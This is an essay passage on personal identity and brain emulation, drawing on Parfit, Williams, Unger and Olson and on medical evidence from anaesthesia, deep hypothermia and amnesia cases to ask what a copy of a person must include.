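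There are also legal and moral reasons to want to know which individual one is dealing with. In a variation Parfit gives in *A Response*, the traveller committed a crime before the scan, and a court convicts the Replica, named Backup. Backup protests that he did not choose his memories and did not exist when the crime took place. Most people would side with him. Parfit thinks this shows that they believe identity involves more than psychological links, since Backup has all of those. If there is no such further fact, and only that fact could make anyone guilty, then nobody deserves to be punished for anything.

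### An individual or a type

A builder can avoid some of these difficulties by aiming to reproduce a pattern rather than an individual. Williams pointed out that a machine that could print one new person from stored brain information could print several. In one sense, they would all be the same person. If the original was Smith, they would all be Smiths. Philosophers call the pattern a type and each instance a token. A room with two Smiths and three Robinsons contains five persons if we count tokens and two if we count types. The word "book" has the same ambiguity, since a shop that sells a thousand copies of one book has sold a thousand tokens of one type.

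Williams's Smiths begin with everything that was in Smith's brain, so a person-type can be more specific than a temperament. One could define Ana's type by her complete state at 3 pm, by her memories and character, or by her character alone. Each definition admits more tokens than the one before. The agency would accept any type whose members accept the same jobs, even if some of them have never heard of Ana.

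Ana's husband is harder to satisfy. Williams imagined loving someone "just as a Mary Smith", which he compared to loving an opera. A person who badly wants to hear *Figaro* will go to an indifferent provincial performance, and the lover would likewise visit a run-down Mary Smith nearby if no better one was available. But once printed, the Mary Smiths have different experiences and become less alike, so somebody might come to love one of them despite her being a Mary Smith. Williams concluded that we should not undervalue the connection between loving a person and the one body that person has.

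Parfit accepts that loving a type would be disturbing, partly because a type is abstract, like a number, and cannot love anyone back. But he denies that the only alternative is to love a body. He borrows from Thomas Nagel the idea of a community in which everyone over thirty enters a machine once a year. The machine destroys the old body and makes only one Replica, which has not aged. If someone had loved Mary Smith for years, Parfit thinks, the love should pass to her Replica without any grief, because the Replica has quasi-memories of their life together. An identical twin could not take her place in this way. By this standard, a model with Ana's character but no memories of her marriage would be something like her twin. Her husband needs a model whose memories of the marriage come from Ana herself.

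Nagel thought that a person is essentially a brain, so each use of the teletransporter would end one person and begin another. Parfit replies that we could still speak of a *series-person*, a being made of a series of brains that stand in Relation R to one another. He names his own Phoenix Parfit. If Nagel is right, Derek Parfit would die in the teletransporter but Phoenix Parfit would not, although the two had shared every thought until then. Before the scan, Ana could also introduce herself as a series-person. This would not change what happens to her, but it would let her refer to something that the scan would not end. Parfit thinks the new concept is an improvement because it follows Relation R, which he considers more important than having the same brain.

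### Surviving in part

Identity is all-or-nothing, but Relation R comes in degrees, and Parfit uses this to make sense of mixed cases. He imagines two people fusing into one. If one loves Wagner and votes Socialist, and the other hates Wagner and votes Conservative, their strongest feelings cancel out and they become "a tone-deaf floating voter". Someone who lived for Socialism and Wagner should regard this as nearly as bad as death. A fusion that changed a person just as much could be welcome if every change were an improvement. So the value of the outcome depends on which features survive as well as on how many. Parfit would gladly let a hypnotist take away his untidiness, his laziness and his fear of flying, although this would reduce his connectedness to his future self.

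Builders could produce a fusion without intending to. If a scan of Ana has gaps and the builder fills them with material from other people's brains, the emulation will be partly Ana and partly a blend of those people. Whether Ana should mind depends on which parts of her brain the scan missed.

Another of Parfit's imaginary peoples reproduces by splitting in two, like amoebae. Eve is the first of them, and Quinquagesima is the fiftieth person in her family tree. An unbroken chain of strong connectedness joins them, but Quinquagesima remembers nothing of Eve's life and shares none of her aims. She has inherited only what everyone in the community has, such as the ability to speak. Parfit says there is no *distinctive* connectedness between them, and he thinks most of us would regard losing all such connections as a serious loss.

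### Whether survival needs anything distinctive

Peter Unger thinks that survival requires the part of the mind that Quinquagesima inherited. In *Identity, Consciousness and Value* (1990), he divides the mind into core psychology and distinctive psychology. The core consists of basic capacities that nearly all people share, such as being conscious, simple reasoning and forming simple intentions. Distinctive psychology is whatever sets one person apart from others, including memories of one's own life, most traits and many particular beliefs. Ana's includes her memory of the wedding, her stubbornness and her knowledge of when the offices close. Unger holds that she could lose all of this and still exist.

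A story that Parfit adapts from Williams makes this easier to believe. Suppose a surgeon will operate on Ana while she is conscious and in agony. During the operation he will flip one switch that removes all her memories, a second that gives her false memories of being Napoleon, and a third that gives her Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give her a reason to expect that the pain will stop being hers, and hearing about the switches will probably make her dread the operation more. One might reply that her short-term memories still form a chain through the operation, so Parfit makes the patient briefly unconscious after her memories are removed, which breaks the chain.

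The way such stories are told can affect what we conclude from them. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams also describes two people, A and B, who seem to exchange bodies. Their friends are struck by how much the person in A's old body now behaves like B, and it is natural to say that B has moved. Yet *Williams's spectrum* lists the small changes that lead from the surgeon's switches to this exchange: A loses his memories, then his character changes, then he acquires invented memories, then memories that fit B, then ones copied from B's brain, and finally B receives A's in return. Ninan (2021) explains in *Williams on the self and the future* that Williams held that imagining such a case from the outside favours the psychological view, while imagining it as one's own future favours the bodily one. Ana's colleagues might therefore think that an emulation was obviously her, while Ana, before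 the scan, found this hard to accept.

In *The Survival of the Sentient*, Unger (2000) bases a test on the inside view. He asks whether you would choose, for purely selfish reasons, to suffer considerable pain now to spare some future being far greater pain. If you would, you believe that being is you. People would make this choice for someone who had their brain and a plastic pump for a heart. Ana would presumably make it for the patient who thinks he is Napoleon, since she expects to be the one in pain.

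Nearly everybody has the same core, so a builder could not preserve Ana just by giving a machine capacities like hers. The machine would be no more her than her neighbour is. Her own core has to continue, and for Unger this requires a suitable physical basis. Unger (1990), in *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, describes his account as psychologically aimed but physically based, and he thinks that Parfit, Shoemaker and others have vastly underrated physical continuity. Rovane (1994), in *Peter Unger Identity, Consciousness and Value*, explains that on Unger's view a ship could survive being taken completely apart but a person could not. A person's parts can be replaced, but only gradually enough for the working system to assimilate the new ones. So Ana would not survive having her brain destroyed and copied, even without errors, but she might survive if engineers replaced her neurons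 a few at a time with devices that worked just as well.

The pain test measures what people believe, as Unger acknowledges, and people may be wrong about themselves. It also assumes that selfish concern follows identity, which Parfit denies. Parfit and Unger disagree about a case in which each half of someone's brain, placed in a new body, becomes a complete person. Both think the original person is neither of the resulting people. Parfit infers that one can have everything that matters without identity. Unger replies that purely selfish concern should then give one no reason to care about either of them, though closely related attitudes might. He considers it nearly absurd to suppose that this kind of concern and survival could diverge without limit.

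### The bodily objection and the reductionist reply

Other philosophers think that survival does not depend on mental contents. Eric Olson argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that each of us is an organism and lasts as long as its life does, a view known as animalism. As Unger reports it, Olson imagines someone whose heart stops for ten minutes. The cortex dies, and with it all memory, thought and consciousness, but the lower brain keeps the body breathing and digesting. If this happened to Ana, Olson would say that the animal in the hospital bed was still her. So on his view Ana could survive without any mental contents, but an emulation that had all of them would still not be her, because it would not be an animal.

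A less strict view, which Parfit calls the Physical Criterion, also ties persons to bodies but holds that a person lasts as long as enough of the brain survives to be the brain of a living person. If surgeons moved Ana's thinking brain into another skull, supporters of this view would say that she went with it, while Olson would say that she stayed with her old body. Neither would accept that she could move to a computer.

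Unger uses his test against Olson. Suppose surgeons replace the dead part of Ana's brain with new tissue, exactly like what she lost but made of different matter. The person who wakes up has her living body and a mind just like hers. Unger says she would not choose to suffer beforehand to spare this person a worse pain, so she does not believe that the surviving organism is her. This answer is much less obvious than the one about the plastic heart. If the surgeons had worked from a scan of her healthy brain, Parfit would say that her relation to the person who woke up was as good as ordinary survival, and many patients might agree with him.

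Parfit's more general reply is that all sides expect too much of the word "same". Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start meeting again under the same name and rules. If the old rules do not cover the case, there may be no answer to whether this is the same club or a new one just like it, even though we know who met and when. Parfit calls such a question empty. He is a reductionist about persons, which means he thinks a person's identity over time, like a club's, consists in more particular facts. For a person, these facts are physical and psychological.

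He supports this with a range of cases in which exact duplicates replace a growing share of someone's cells. When 1 per cent are replaced, the resulting person is clearly the original. Replacing 100 per cent amounts to teletransportation, and most people would say that the original has died. Anyone who thinks there must always be an answer to whether the original survives has to believe that, somewhere in between, a few more cells make the difference between life and death. A reductionist can say that, in the middle cases, "she survives" and "someone just like her replaces her" are two descriptions of the same outcome.

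One could still care about keeping the original brain. Parfit compares this to wanting to keep one's own wedding ring rather than accept an exact copy. He finds the wish understandable if it is mild and irrational if it is strong. An animalist could accept much of the argument about empty questions, since organisms can also have borderline cases, and still insist that an emulation is clearly not the original organism. The case against caring strongly about the original brain therefore depends heavily on the ring comparison, and people who dread the scanner will think the comparison leaves out what they fear.

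The claim that being destroyed and copied is as good as ordinary survival can also be used against reductionists, since it implies that ordinary survival is no better. Some philosophers conclude that, if Parfit is right about what we are, none of us has any special reason to care about our own future. Parfit concedes that his claims about Relation R do not rule this out.

Ana might get further by separating two kinds of concern that Parfit distinguishes. Direct concerns include the fear of pain and death, while derivative concerns come from wanting to finish a piece of work or protect people we love. An emulation that kept her intentions, her skill as a translator and her love for her husband could satisfy her derivative concerns even if Olson is right and it is not her. For that purpose, she can say fairly exactly what the emulation must contain. It would not need the phone number unless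 she had promised to call it.

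## Whether to include short-term memory and passing moods

If Ana hopes to live on as an emulation, she will probably want it to have her memories, her skills and her love for her husband. She is less likely to care whether it has a phone number she was repeating to herself or a passing annoyance. People lose such thoughts and moods all the time, sometimes because of drugs or surgery, and how those people fare afterwards is some evidence of what an emulation could do without.

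### Parfit's sleeping pill

Parfit sometimes took a sleeping pill that left him awake for an hour, but the next morning he couldn't remember the second half of that hour. He imagines solving a practical problem during that half-hour and deciding what to do. Normally the decision would be enough, but the man who woke up would know nothing about it, so Parfit would have to write him a letter, as if to somebody else, and leave it where he was bound to find it. He did once find such a letter under his razor that he had no memory of writing.

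Parfit uses the pill to defend his view of the Branch-Line Case, where the traveller lives on for a few days after the scan. The Replica on Mars lacks the traveller's thoughts since the scan, and the man who wakes up after taking the pill has the same kind of gap. Parfit concludes that the gap is at most slightly inconvenient. Speaks (2018), in *Personal identity and division*, points out that the idea of taking such a pill doesn't terrify us. Remembering the half-hour would be only a little better than forgetting it.

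The pill is better evidence about missing thoughts than about Replicas. Someone could agree that losing half an hour of thoughts matters little and still believe that the scanner kills people. That would be an objection to copying Ana at all, so adding the phone number to the copy would not answer it.

Parfit says the pill causes retrograde amnesia, which usually means losing memories from before the cause of the amnesia. But he had already taken the pill when the forgotten half-hour began, so it probably stopped his brain from storing new memories rather than erasing old ones. If so, a detailed enough scan during that half-hour could have preserved a solution that his brain was about to lose.

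### Pruss's two missing hours

The philosopher Alexander Pruss poses a puzzle for the view that memory makes someone the same person over time. Sam suffers a trauma at 4 pm and permanently forgets everything since 2 pm. At 5 pm he remembers being the man of 1 pm, so on the memory theory he is that man. The Sam of 3 pm also remembered being the man of 1 pm, so the Sam of 3 pm and the Sam of 5 pm must be the same person on this theory.

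In a second story, someone copies Sam's memories into a spare brain at 2 pm. The spare brain, called Bissam, immediately travels forward in time to 4 pm, when somebody kills Sam. The pattern of memories is the same in both stories. Somebody lives through two hours that nobody later remembers, and somebody at 5 pm remembers everything up to 2 pm. Yet the second story looks like fission, in which one person's memories continue in two people. Many memory theorists think that fission ends the original person's life, since he can't be both of the people who result. Pruss argues that they should therefore think that forgetting two hours also ends a person's life.

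The same reasoning applies to dreams. A dreamer keeps some of the memories of the person who went to bed, if only memories of skills, and so does the person who wakes up. But the waker often doesn't remember the dream. If fission kills, we would not survive the nights whose dreams we forget. Pruss concludes that memory theorists should give up the claim that fission kills. He thinks their best alternative is to say there were two people all along, which he also considers absurd.

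Someone who counts other psychological links as well as memories, as Parfit does, can reply that only the second story involves fission. In the first story, Sam's patience, his skills and nearly all his beliefs at 5 pm come from those he had at 3.59 pm. In the second, nothing that happens to Sam after 2 pm has any effect on Bissam. Parfit, however, writes of his own pill example that the man who wakes up will not be psychologically continuous with him as he is during the lost half-hour. This seems too strong by his own criterion, because his character and most of his beliefs last through the night.

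If Ana is scanned at two o'clock and dies at four, an emulation made from the scan is like Bissam without the time travel. One could argue that the emulation isn't Ana because it has a different brain or because her life had branched, but the two missing hours alone would be a poor reason.

### What patients keep after anaesthesia and cooling

General anaesthesia interrupts a train of thought much more thoroughly than a distraction does, and people normally wake up from it as themselves. *Recovery of memory retention after anesthesia with remimazolam* (Nobukuni, Shirozu and colleagues, 2023) reports what 66 patients remembered of the day of their breast surgery. Staff showed each patient a digit just before the anaesthetic. A day later, every patient remembered the digit and five events from before the anaesthetic, such as the fitting of the mask.

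So being unconscious for two or three hours doesn't necessarily erase even a trivial memory such as a digit. But the patients had presumably begun to store the digit in long-term memory before the drug took effect, and a thought from the last few seconds might be less likely to survive. Nobukuni and colleagues cite a study of women having caesareans in which those who received the sedative midazolam recalled 58 per cent of the cards they had seen a minute before the injection, compared with 88 per cent for women who received no sedative. That study did not assign the drug at random, and other trials found no such loss.

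The more striking losses came after the operation. Once the patients could say their own names, staff asked them to identify pictures of a car, a dog, a banana and an umbrella. The next day, patients who had received the anaesthetic propofol remembered a median of two pictures, and those who had received remimazolam, a newer relative of midazolam, remembered a median of none. For a while these patients could answer questions but stored very little. This is a reason to distinguish the contents of Ana's short-term memory from her ability to use it. An emulation could start without the phone number, but it would be badly disabled if it couldn't hold any number in mind or store what it heard.

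Surgeons repairing the aorta, the main artery from the heart, sometimes cool the patient deeply and stop the circulation. *Cerebral protection* (Hughes, Browndyke and Mathew, 2024) reports that the electrical activity that scalp sensors can detect becomes intermittent at about 24 °C and stops at about 18 °C on average, though some patients need to be much colder. During rewarming, the activity returns in bursts at about 21 °C and becomes continuous at about 30 °C.

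Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, looked for signs of consciousness in 36 patients during such operations. They obtained usable brain recordings from only nine. While the blood was not circulating, six recordings were flat and three showed slow waves of a kind also seen in sleep. The team set up headphones to play the words "apple, pear, banana" during the arrest. None of the 35 patients interviewed later remembered hearing them. Three did name those fruits when asked to pick three at random, which the team considers a possible sign of unconscious learning. But many people would think of those fruits first, so it could easily have been luck.

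A flat scalp recording doesn't prove that every neuron was silent, but an ordinary train of thought probably couldn't continue while the recording was flat. If Ana could have such an operation and still wake up as herself, then keeping someone's memories and character doesn't require continuous mental activity.

The operation can impair thinking, however. Hughes and colleagues describe a trial in which about 40 per cent of patients had declined substantially in at least one area, such as attention or verbal memory, four weeks later, even when the circulation had stopped for less than 20 minutes. Every patient had both the surgery and the circulatory arrest, so it is hard to tell which caused the decline. Surgeons also kept cold blood flowing to the brain while circulation to the rest of the body was stopped. In any case, brain injury is a more likely explanation than an interrupted thought,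 which would hardly lower someone's score on a memory test a month later.

### How the brain holds a phone number

Neuroscientists have two main explanations of short-term memory. The older one is that neurons keep firing for as long as someone holds an item in mind. In the 1970s, researchers recorded such firing in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in monkeys doing memory tasks. Later studies found that many neurons fire persistently only for a particular remembered item. Persistent firing remains the dominant model, according to *Intermittent rate coding and cue-specific ensembles support working memory*. It also seems to affect behaviour. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* cites experiments in which errors were more likely on trials with weaker firing.

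In the newer explanation, the memory can survive in the synapses while the neurons are mostly quiet. When a neuron fires, it briefly changes the strength of its connections to other neurons, partly through a build-up of calcium. While that change lasts, the pattern of stronger and weaker connections holds a trace of what caused the firing. The main reason for taking this seriously, according to *A functional spiking-neuron model of activity-silent working memory in humans*, is that researchers have found intermittent firing, or none, while people were still holding something in memory.

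In one experiment, people had to remember the position of a square. Brain activity related to the square came and went during the delay, even when they had consciously seen it. *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* explains that a later cue could reactivate a memory held in slowly fading synaptic changes. In other experiments, a magnetic pulse to the head during the delay made the remembered item detectable again in recordings of brain activity.

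The two explanations are compatible. Short bursts of firing could renew the synaptic changes, which could hold the memory until the next burst. *Mechanisms of distributed working memory in a large-scale network of macaque neocortex* similarly argues that temporary strengthening of synapses can help sustain a pattern of firing.

On either explanation, a scan of the brain's structure alone would probably miss Ana's phone number. The scan might show every neuron and connection, but firing leaves no immediate mark on the wiring. The temporary synaptic changes depend on things like calcium levels, which a record of shapes and connections would not include. Ana's annoyance would be difficult to recover too, since moods involve patterns of activity and chemical signals in the brain and the rest of the body. A builder can therefore choose whether to include her exact passing state only if the scan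 also records activity and chemistry at the moment it is taken.

### How quickly a mood loses its influence

Even if a builder could capture Ana's annoyance, it might soon stop making a difference. Let $r(t)$ be the correlation between her mood now and her mood $t$ hours later, measured in both cases as a departure from her usual mood. Suppose that this correlation starts at 1 and halves every hour, so that

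$$r(t) = 2^{-t}$$

The share of the variation in her later mood that her present mood explains is the square of the correlation:

$$r(t)^2 = 4^{-t}$$

After one hour the correlation is 0.5, and Ana's mood at 3 pm explains 25 per cent of the variation in her mood at 4 pm. After two hours it explains about 6 per cent. After five hours the correlation is about 0.03, and it explains about 0.1 per cent. Knowing that Ana was annoyed at 3 pm is therefore almost no help in predicting how she will feel at 8 pm.

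The hourly halving is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If the correlation halved once a day instead, Ana's mood at 3 pm would still explain about 75 per cent of the variation five hours later. Grief or depression can last for months, and treating either as a passing mood would be a serious mistake. The calculation also leaves out her usual mood, which doesn't fade this way and belongs with her character.

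The calculation is also limited because it averages over many afternoons, and a passing state on any one of them can have lasting effects. Suppose that being annoyed raises the chance that Ana will resign that afternoon from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. This hardly changes the forecast, but if she does resign, she may move to another city and spend the next ten years differently.

Including Ana's annoyance in an emulation makes it more likely to resign, but resignation remains unlikely. If 1,000 emulations all started out annoyed, we would expect only three to resign. To reproduce the particular path of Ana's life, a builder would have to include the annoyance and also reproduce the noise in her brain and everything that happened around her. The exact passing state is much more useful for predicting the next few seconds. If she has already dialled six digits of the number, she will almost certainly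 dial the seventh.

Some recent thoughts matter because other people are relying on them. If Ana promises a colleague at 2.59 pm that she will check a date, the colleague will expect her to do it, but an emulation without her last few minutes won't know she promised. Before the scan, Ana could write down anything she has just promised or decided, as in Parfit's example of the letter under the razor. A note is enough for keeping a promise, even though reading it is not the same as remembering. It wouldn't help as much with a half-formed idea that she can't yet put into words. If she was about to see how to translate a difficult line, the emulation might work it out from the same knowledge, or might never do so.

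### Experiences that leave no memory

The argument from forgetting can go too far, because an experience that nobody will remember still happened and may have been important.

Patients can be conscious during an operation and not remember it afterwards. They often receive a drug that paralyses them, so they could not move even if they were conscious. To check for consciousness, anaesthetists can tighten a cuff around one arm before giving the drug, which keeps the drug out of the forearm, and then ask the patient to squeeze a hand. *General Anesthesia* describes this method and notes that asking patients after they recover misses many experiences, because few of them leave memories that patients can report.

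In an international study of 338 patients under general anaesthesia, about one in ten responded to commands after doctors inserted a breathing tube. None of them remembered the commands, according to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022). A story with the same title on Scimex, a science news service, adds that one participant clearly recalled the surgery itself.

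People who don't respond may also be having experiences. *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* describes interviews with volunteers about a period when they were unresponsive under one of three drugs. Of those interviewed, 4 of 11 reported experiences such as dreams after propofol, 5 of 11 after sevoflurane and 15 of 18 after dexmedetomidine.

Doctors have long given benzodiazepines, the family of drugs that includes midazolam and remimazolam, partly so that a patient who woke during surgery would not remember it. Guo, Cheng and Yi (2026) argue in *Reassessing pharmacologic amnesia* that this is a poor safeguard. These drugs don't relieve pain, so a patient could suffer and later be unable to say so. The amnesia is also incomplete and unpredictable at the doses doctors commonly give before surgery.

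The 2014 editorial *Why philosophy is important to medical ethics* discusses an anaesthetist who notices that a patient is awake and only then gives a drug to induce amnesia. The evidence Nobukuni and colleagues review suggests this may be too late, because such drugs mostly block new memories and leave existing ones intact.

The editorial compares such cases to one of Parfit's, in which a patient must have a very painful operation without anaesthetic and will then receive a drug that makes him forget it. Parfit thinks most of us would be concerned about the pain beforehand, even if we knew we would not remember it. Someone who knows he is about to die will also be concerned to learn that his death will be painful, although he will have no memories afterwards. Once the operation is over, our attitude changes. Parfit would rather have had ten hours of forgotten pain yesterday than face one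 hour of it later today.

A passing state can matter a great deal to the person in it, but that isn't much of a reason to copy it. If Ana is in pain at 3 pm, copying the pain into an emulation won't relieve hers, and if the emulation is conscious, it will be in pain too. If the snapshot is taken when she is ill or frightened of the scanner, an exact copy would begin its life ill or frightened. Whether it would be wrong to end a copy that had run for only a few minutes is a separate question, and the fact that nobody would remember those minutes doesn't settle it.

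### Choosing a starting state

A written profile can omit Ana's mood, but a running emulation has to start in some state. Each simulated neuron needs an initial voltage, and each simulated chemical needs an initial level. If the builder leaves out Ana's exact state at 3 pm, they must supply a different starting state.

The cooled patients are encouraging because when surgeons warm the brain, it produces a new pattern of activity by itself, without anyone restoring the one from before the operation. An emulation might likewise start in something like deep sleep and wake up with a mood of its own. However, a cooled brain keeps much of its chemistry, which a scan might not record. If the builder chose the missing values badly, the emulation might have a seizure.

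The emulation should also start in a state that Ana could plausibly have been in. A drowsy or mildly cheerful state would do, but an emulation that started in a manic state might make promises in its first hour that she would never have made. So the builder needs to know something about her usual range of moods, even without knowing which mood she was in at 3 pm.

If Ana wants to survive, an ordinary waking state and a note of her recent promises would probably be enough. Her husband might ask for a little more. If they had an important conversation at ten to three, a scan at half past two would be too early, because he would want the emulation to remember the conversation. The translation agency wants to know on Tuesday whether she will take a job on Friday, so a record of her annoyance is useful only if the annoyance is likely to last or have lasting effects. The publisher can choose a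 good moment to consult her, which need not be the moment of the scan.

Ana's exact state would be essential if she had seen a road accident at 3 pm and investigators wanted to know what she noticed. They would need what she was seeing and thinking at that moment, and enough of her knowledge to make sense of it. An emulation that started the next morning in a better mood could only tell them what she remembered.

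## How much of a person's memories and knowledge to include

An emulation of Ana can start in an ordinary mood and without the phone number, but its builder must still decide how much of her past to include. Perhaps she can recall 20,000 events. It isn't obvious whether an emulation with only 2,000 of them would represent her adequately, or whether one with none would be a badly injured Ana or a different person with her manners. Nobody can build either emulation yet, but operations, infections and accidents have destroyed much of the episodic memory of a few people, and their families and doctors have described what they were like afterwards.

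### Three people who lost their episodic memory

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, including much of both hippocampi, from Henry Molaison, a 27-year-old man with severe epilepsy. Scientists knew him as H.M. until he died in 2008. The operation reduced his seizures but left him almost completely unable to form new episodic memories. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and reread the same magazines without finding them familiar. He had also lost some earlier memories, such as the death of a favourite uncle three years before the operation. Yet he could hold a number in mind by repeating it, and he scored above average on an intelligence test. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He became good at this over three days, although he did not remember having tried it before.

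Clive Wearing, an English conductor and expert on Renaissance music, caught a viral infection of the brain in 1985. After that he could keep track of events for less than a minute. In his diaries he wrote repeatedly that he had just woken up for the first time, and crossed out the earlier entries. But he could still read music, play the piano and conduct a choir, and he still loved his wife, Deborah. When she came into the room he greeted her as if she had been away for years, even if she had only gone out to make tea.

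K.C., a Canadian, rode his motorcycle off the road in 1981 and was unconscious for about three days. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, a study of close relationships in people with amnesia, he could no longer re-experience any event from his life or imagine one in his future. But he kept most of the facts he had learned before the accident, about the world and himself, and his language and working memory were normal. He had been an extrovert who looked for thrills, but after the accident he was polite and friendly but quiet, and he rarely started a conversation.

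All three men kept far more than a representation would if its builder left out the person's past. H.M. knew a good deal about his life before the operation, so his case doesn't show what someone with no past would be like. Wearing's feelings for his wife began when his memory was normal, so his case doesn't show that a person could come to love someone without remembering them. His infection also damaged some of his general knowledge. K.C.'s character changed, but his injuries extended well beyond the hippocampus, and nobody can say how much of the change came from losing his memories.

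Amnesia cases are better evidence about an emulation made from a brain scan, with some memories deleted or inaccessible, than about a model that never had those memories. Amnesia can remove the memory of an event but leave the event's other effects. H.M. forgot practising with the mirror but kept the skill. If a builder reconstructs Ana from records and leaves out the strict teacher who made her check every doubtful word, the reconstruction may also lack the habit of checking, unless another record captures it.

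### How K.C. knew his own character

Endel Tulving, the psychologist who introduced the term "episodic memory", gave K.C. a list of adjectives for traits and asked him how well each one described him. The study was published in 1993, more than ten years after the accident. K.C.'s mother also rated her son's traits, both as they were at the time of the study and as they had been before the accident. K.C.'s ratings matched her ratings of him at the time of the study but not her ratings of him before the accident. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) reviews this study and several later ones.

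This result is informative because K.C.'s character had changed. If he had been relying on what he knew about himself before 1981, he would have described the earlier K.C. His agreement with his mother also doesn't seem to come merely from both of them describing him favourably, as most people do of themselves and a mother may do of her son. If it did, his answers should have fitted her description of the younger man about equally well, assuming that was favourable too. K.C. seems to have known the character he had acquired since the accident, although he couldn't remember anything he had done since then.

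Tulving concluded that K.C. knew his own traits the same way he knew other facts about the world. If so, he could have learned them from other people. He lived with his parents, who may often have remarked that he had become quiet. The study also had only one subject, and his mother was the only judge of his traits.

Stanley Klein, a psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and his colleagues found something similar in other patients. W.J., a student, hit her head and for a while could not recall any events from the previous six months, which included her first term at university. She described what she had been like at university five days after the injury and again three weeks later, when her memory had returned, and the two descriptions agreed. Her description of herself at school was rather different, so she wasn't just relying on older memories.

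D.B. lost his episodic memory when his heart stopped and his brain went without oxygen. He could not recall a single specific event from before or after, and he had also lost some factual knowledge. Still, his ratings of his own traits agreed with his daughter's ratings of him, but his ratings of her no longer agreed reliably with her ratings of herself. *The multiplicity of self*, by Klein and Gangi, uses such findings to support the view that self-knowledge consists of several parts, and that summaries of one's own traits can survive when memories of events do not. D.B.'s case also points to a risk for builders, since a representation of Ana might describe its own character perfectly but have only a vague idea of what her husband is like.

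Other patients did not update their knowledge of themselves as they changed. K.R., who had Alzheimer's disease, described herself as she had been before the illness. She still knew her daughter's character, but not that of the carer she had met two and a half years earlier. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* attributes the difference between K.R. and K.C. to semantic memory, which was badly impaired in her and largely intact in him. This is plausible, but K.C. had best retained facts he learned before the accident, and his character changed after it. So either he could still learn some new facts, perhaps slowly and through many repetitions, or he knew his character in some other way.

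*Who Are You?*, a 2021 study of seven people with severe amnesia for new events, suggests that K.C. may not be typical. The patients filled in a standard personality questionnaire five times over a year. Their answers were stable but differed from how their carers described them. The difference shrank when the carers described the patients as they had been before their brain injuries, which suggests that the patients' views of themselves were out of date. Perhaps K.C. had better semantic learning than these seven, or parents who talked more about how he had changed. His case alone doesn't show that people in general can keep track of their own character without remembering what they do.

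Juskenaite and colleagues offer an explanation, which they call introspective computation, that needs no stored self-knowledge. A patient asked whether she is independent might briefly imagine a problem she can't solve, notice whether her first impulse is to ask for help, and answer accordingly. This would explain D.B. and K.C. equally well, since an impulse to act comes from the character a person has now. Questioning patients just after a change of character, before they had time to learn about it, would test the explanation, but as of 2016 the team knew of no study that had done so.

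If Tulving is right, the builder of an emulation has to preserve both Ana's patience and her knowledge that she is patient. If introspection is enough, an emulation with her dispositions could work out from them that it is patient. Either way, it doesn't need memories of the hundreds of afternoons on which she was patient. It does need some way to keep its picture of itself up to date, or after ten years it might be short-tempered and still sincerely describe itself as patient.

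### Whether amnesic people are still selves and moral agents

Carl Craver, a philosopher who took part in research with K.C., doubts that people like him are trapped in a permanent present, as writers on amnesia have often described them. In Washington University's *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’*, he says such claims sound empirical although nobody has tested what these patients know about time. A 2012 experiment by Donna Kwan, Craver and others asked K.C. to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. He valued the later sums less the longer he would have to wait, about as steeply and consistently as healthy people do. He could not imagine himself spending the money next year, but he understood that next year was coming and that he would be there.

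Craver argued the same year, in *A Preliminary Case for Amnesic Selves*, that people with episodic amnesia are still selves and moral agents. Someone like K.C. does seem able to do much of what we ask of a moral agent. He could understand what other people wanted, give reasons for a choice and treat people politely because of his character, none of which obviously requires reliving the past.

Answering for past actions is harder. If K.C. had insulted a neighbour on Monday, by Wednesday he could have apologised only if someone told him about it, and he would have had to take their word for it. We could blame him for the insult when he made it, but it would be unreasonable to blame him on Wednesday for not having apologised. So he could be a moral agent and still need other people to keep track of what he should make amends for.

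H.C.'s case helps to partly separate the effects of losing episodic memory from those of K.C.'s other injuries. *Imagining Other People’s Experiences in a Person with Impaired Episodic Memory* reports that her hippocampus was about half the usual size because her brain lacked oxygen around the time of her premature birth. Her episodic memory never developed normally, but she finished an ordinary secondary school, formed a normal number of close relationships and was engaged by the age of 23. However, her memory was impaired rather than absent, and a brain that develops with a small hippocampus may compensate for it. An adult who suddenly lost their memories might manage much less well.

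None of these people needed evidence to feel that they were themselves. Klein (2014), in *Sameness and the self*, separates the feeling of being the same person over time from the evidence for it, and thinks the feeling comes directly, without reasoning from remembered facts. If he is right, an emulation of Ana with hardly any of her memories might feel sure that it was Ana, so her husband should not take its confidence as a sign that the builder had included enough.

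### Shared, professional and private knowledge

Other people also know most of what Ana knows, such as that water is wet, that shops close at night and that weddings usually involve guests. A builder doesn't have to get this knowledge from Ana, because any competent model of a person in her society would include it. The builder does have to learn about her gaps and mistakes, since a model that knows every capital city will be bad at predicting her pub quiz answers if she doesn't know them all.

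Ana's knowledge of Portuguese and of contract law is less common, but thousands of translators share it. Only a small part of it may be peculiar to her, such as a dislike of one standard rendering or a mistaken belief about a legal term. The publisher could get the rest from another translator or a good dictionary. A representation would need her skill as well as her knowledge, because a list of grammatical rules would not make it fluent. But H.M.'s tracing and Wearing's conducting suggest that a skill can survive without any memory of the lessons, so the representation can probably leave out Ana's memories of evenings with a textbook.

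Ana also knows things that no one else knows. Her will is in a biscuit tin behind the boiler. A friend once confided that her husband is not her son's father. These facts contain far less information than a language, but a model could not infer them from any amount of general knowledge.

A simple formula explains why the same fact can be negligible for one purpose and essential for another. Let $p$ be the chance that a question put to the representation depends on some item of knowledge, $g$ the chance that the representation would answer correctly without that item, and $v$ the value of a correct answer. If including the item guarantees a correct answer, the expected gain per question is

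$$p(1-g)v$$

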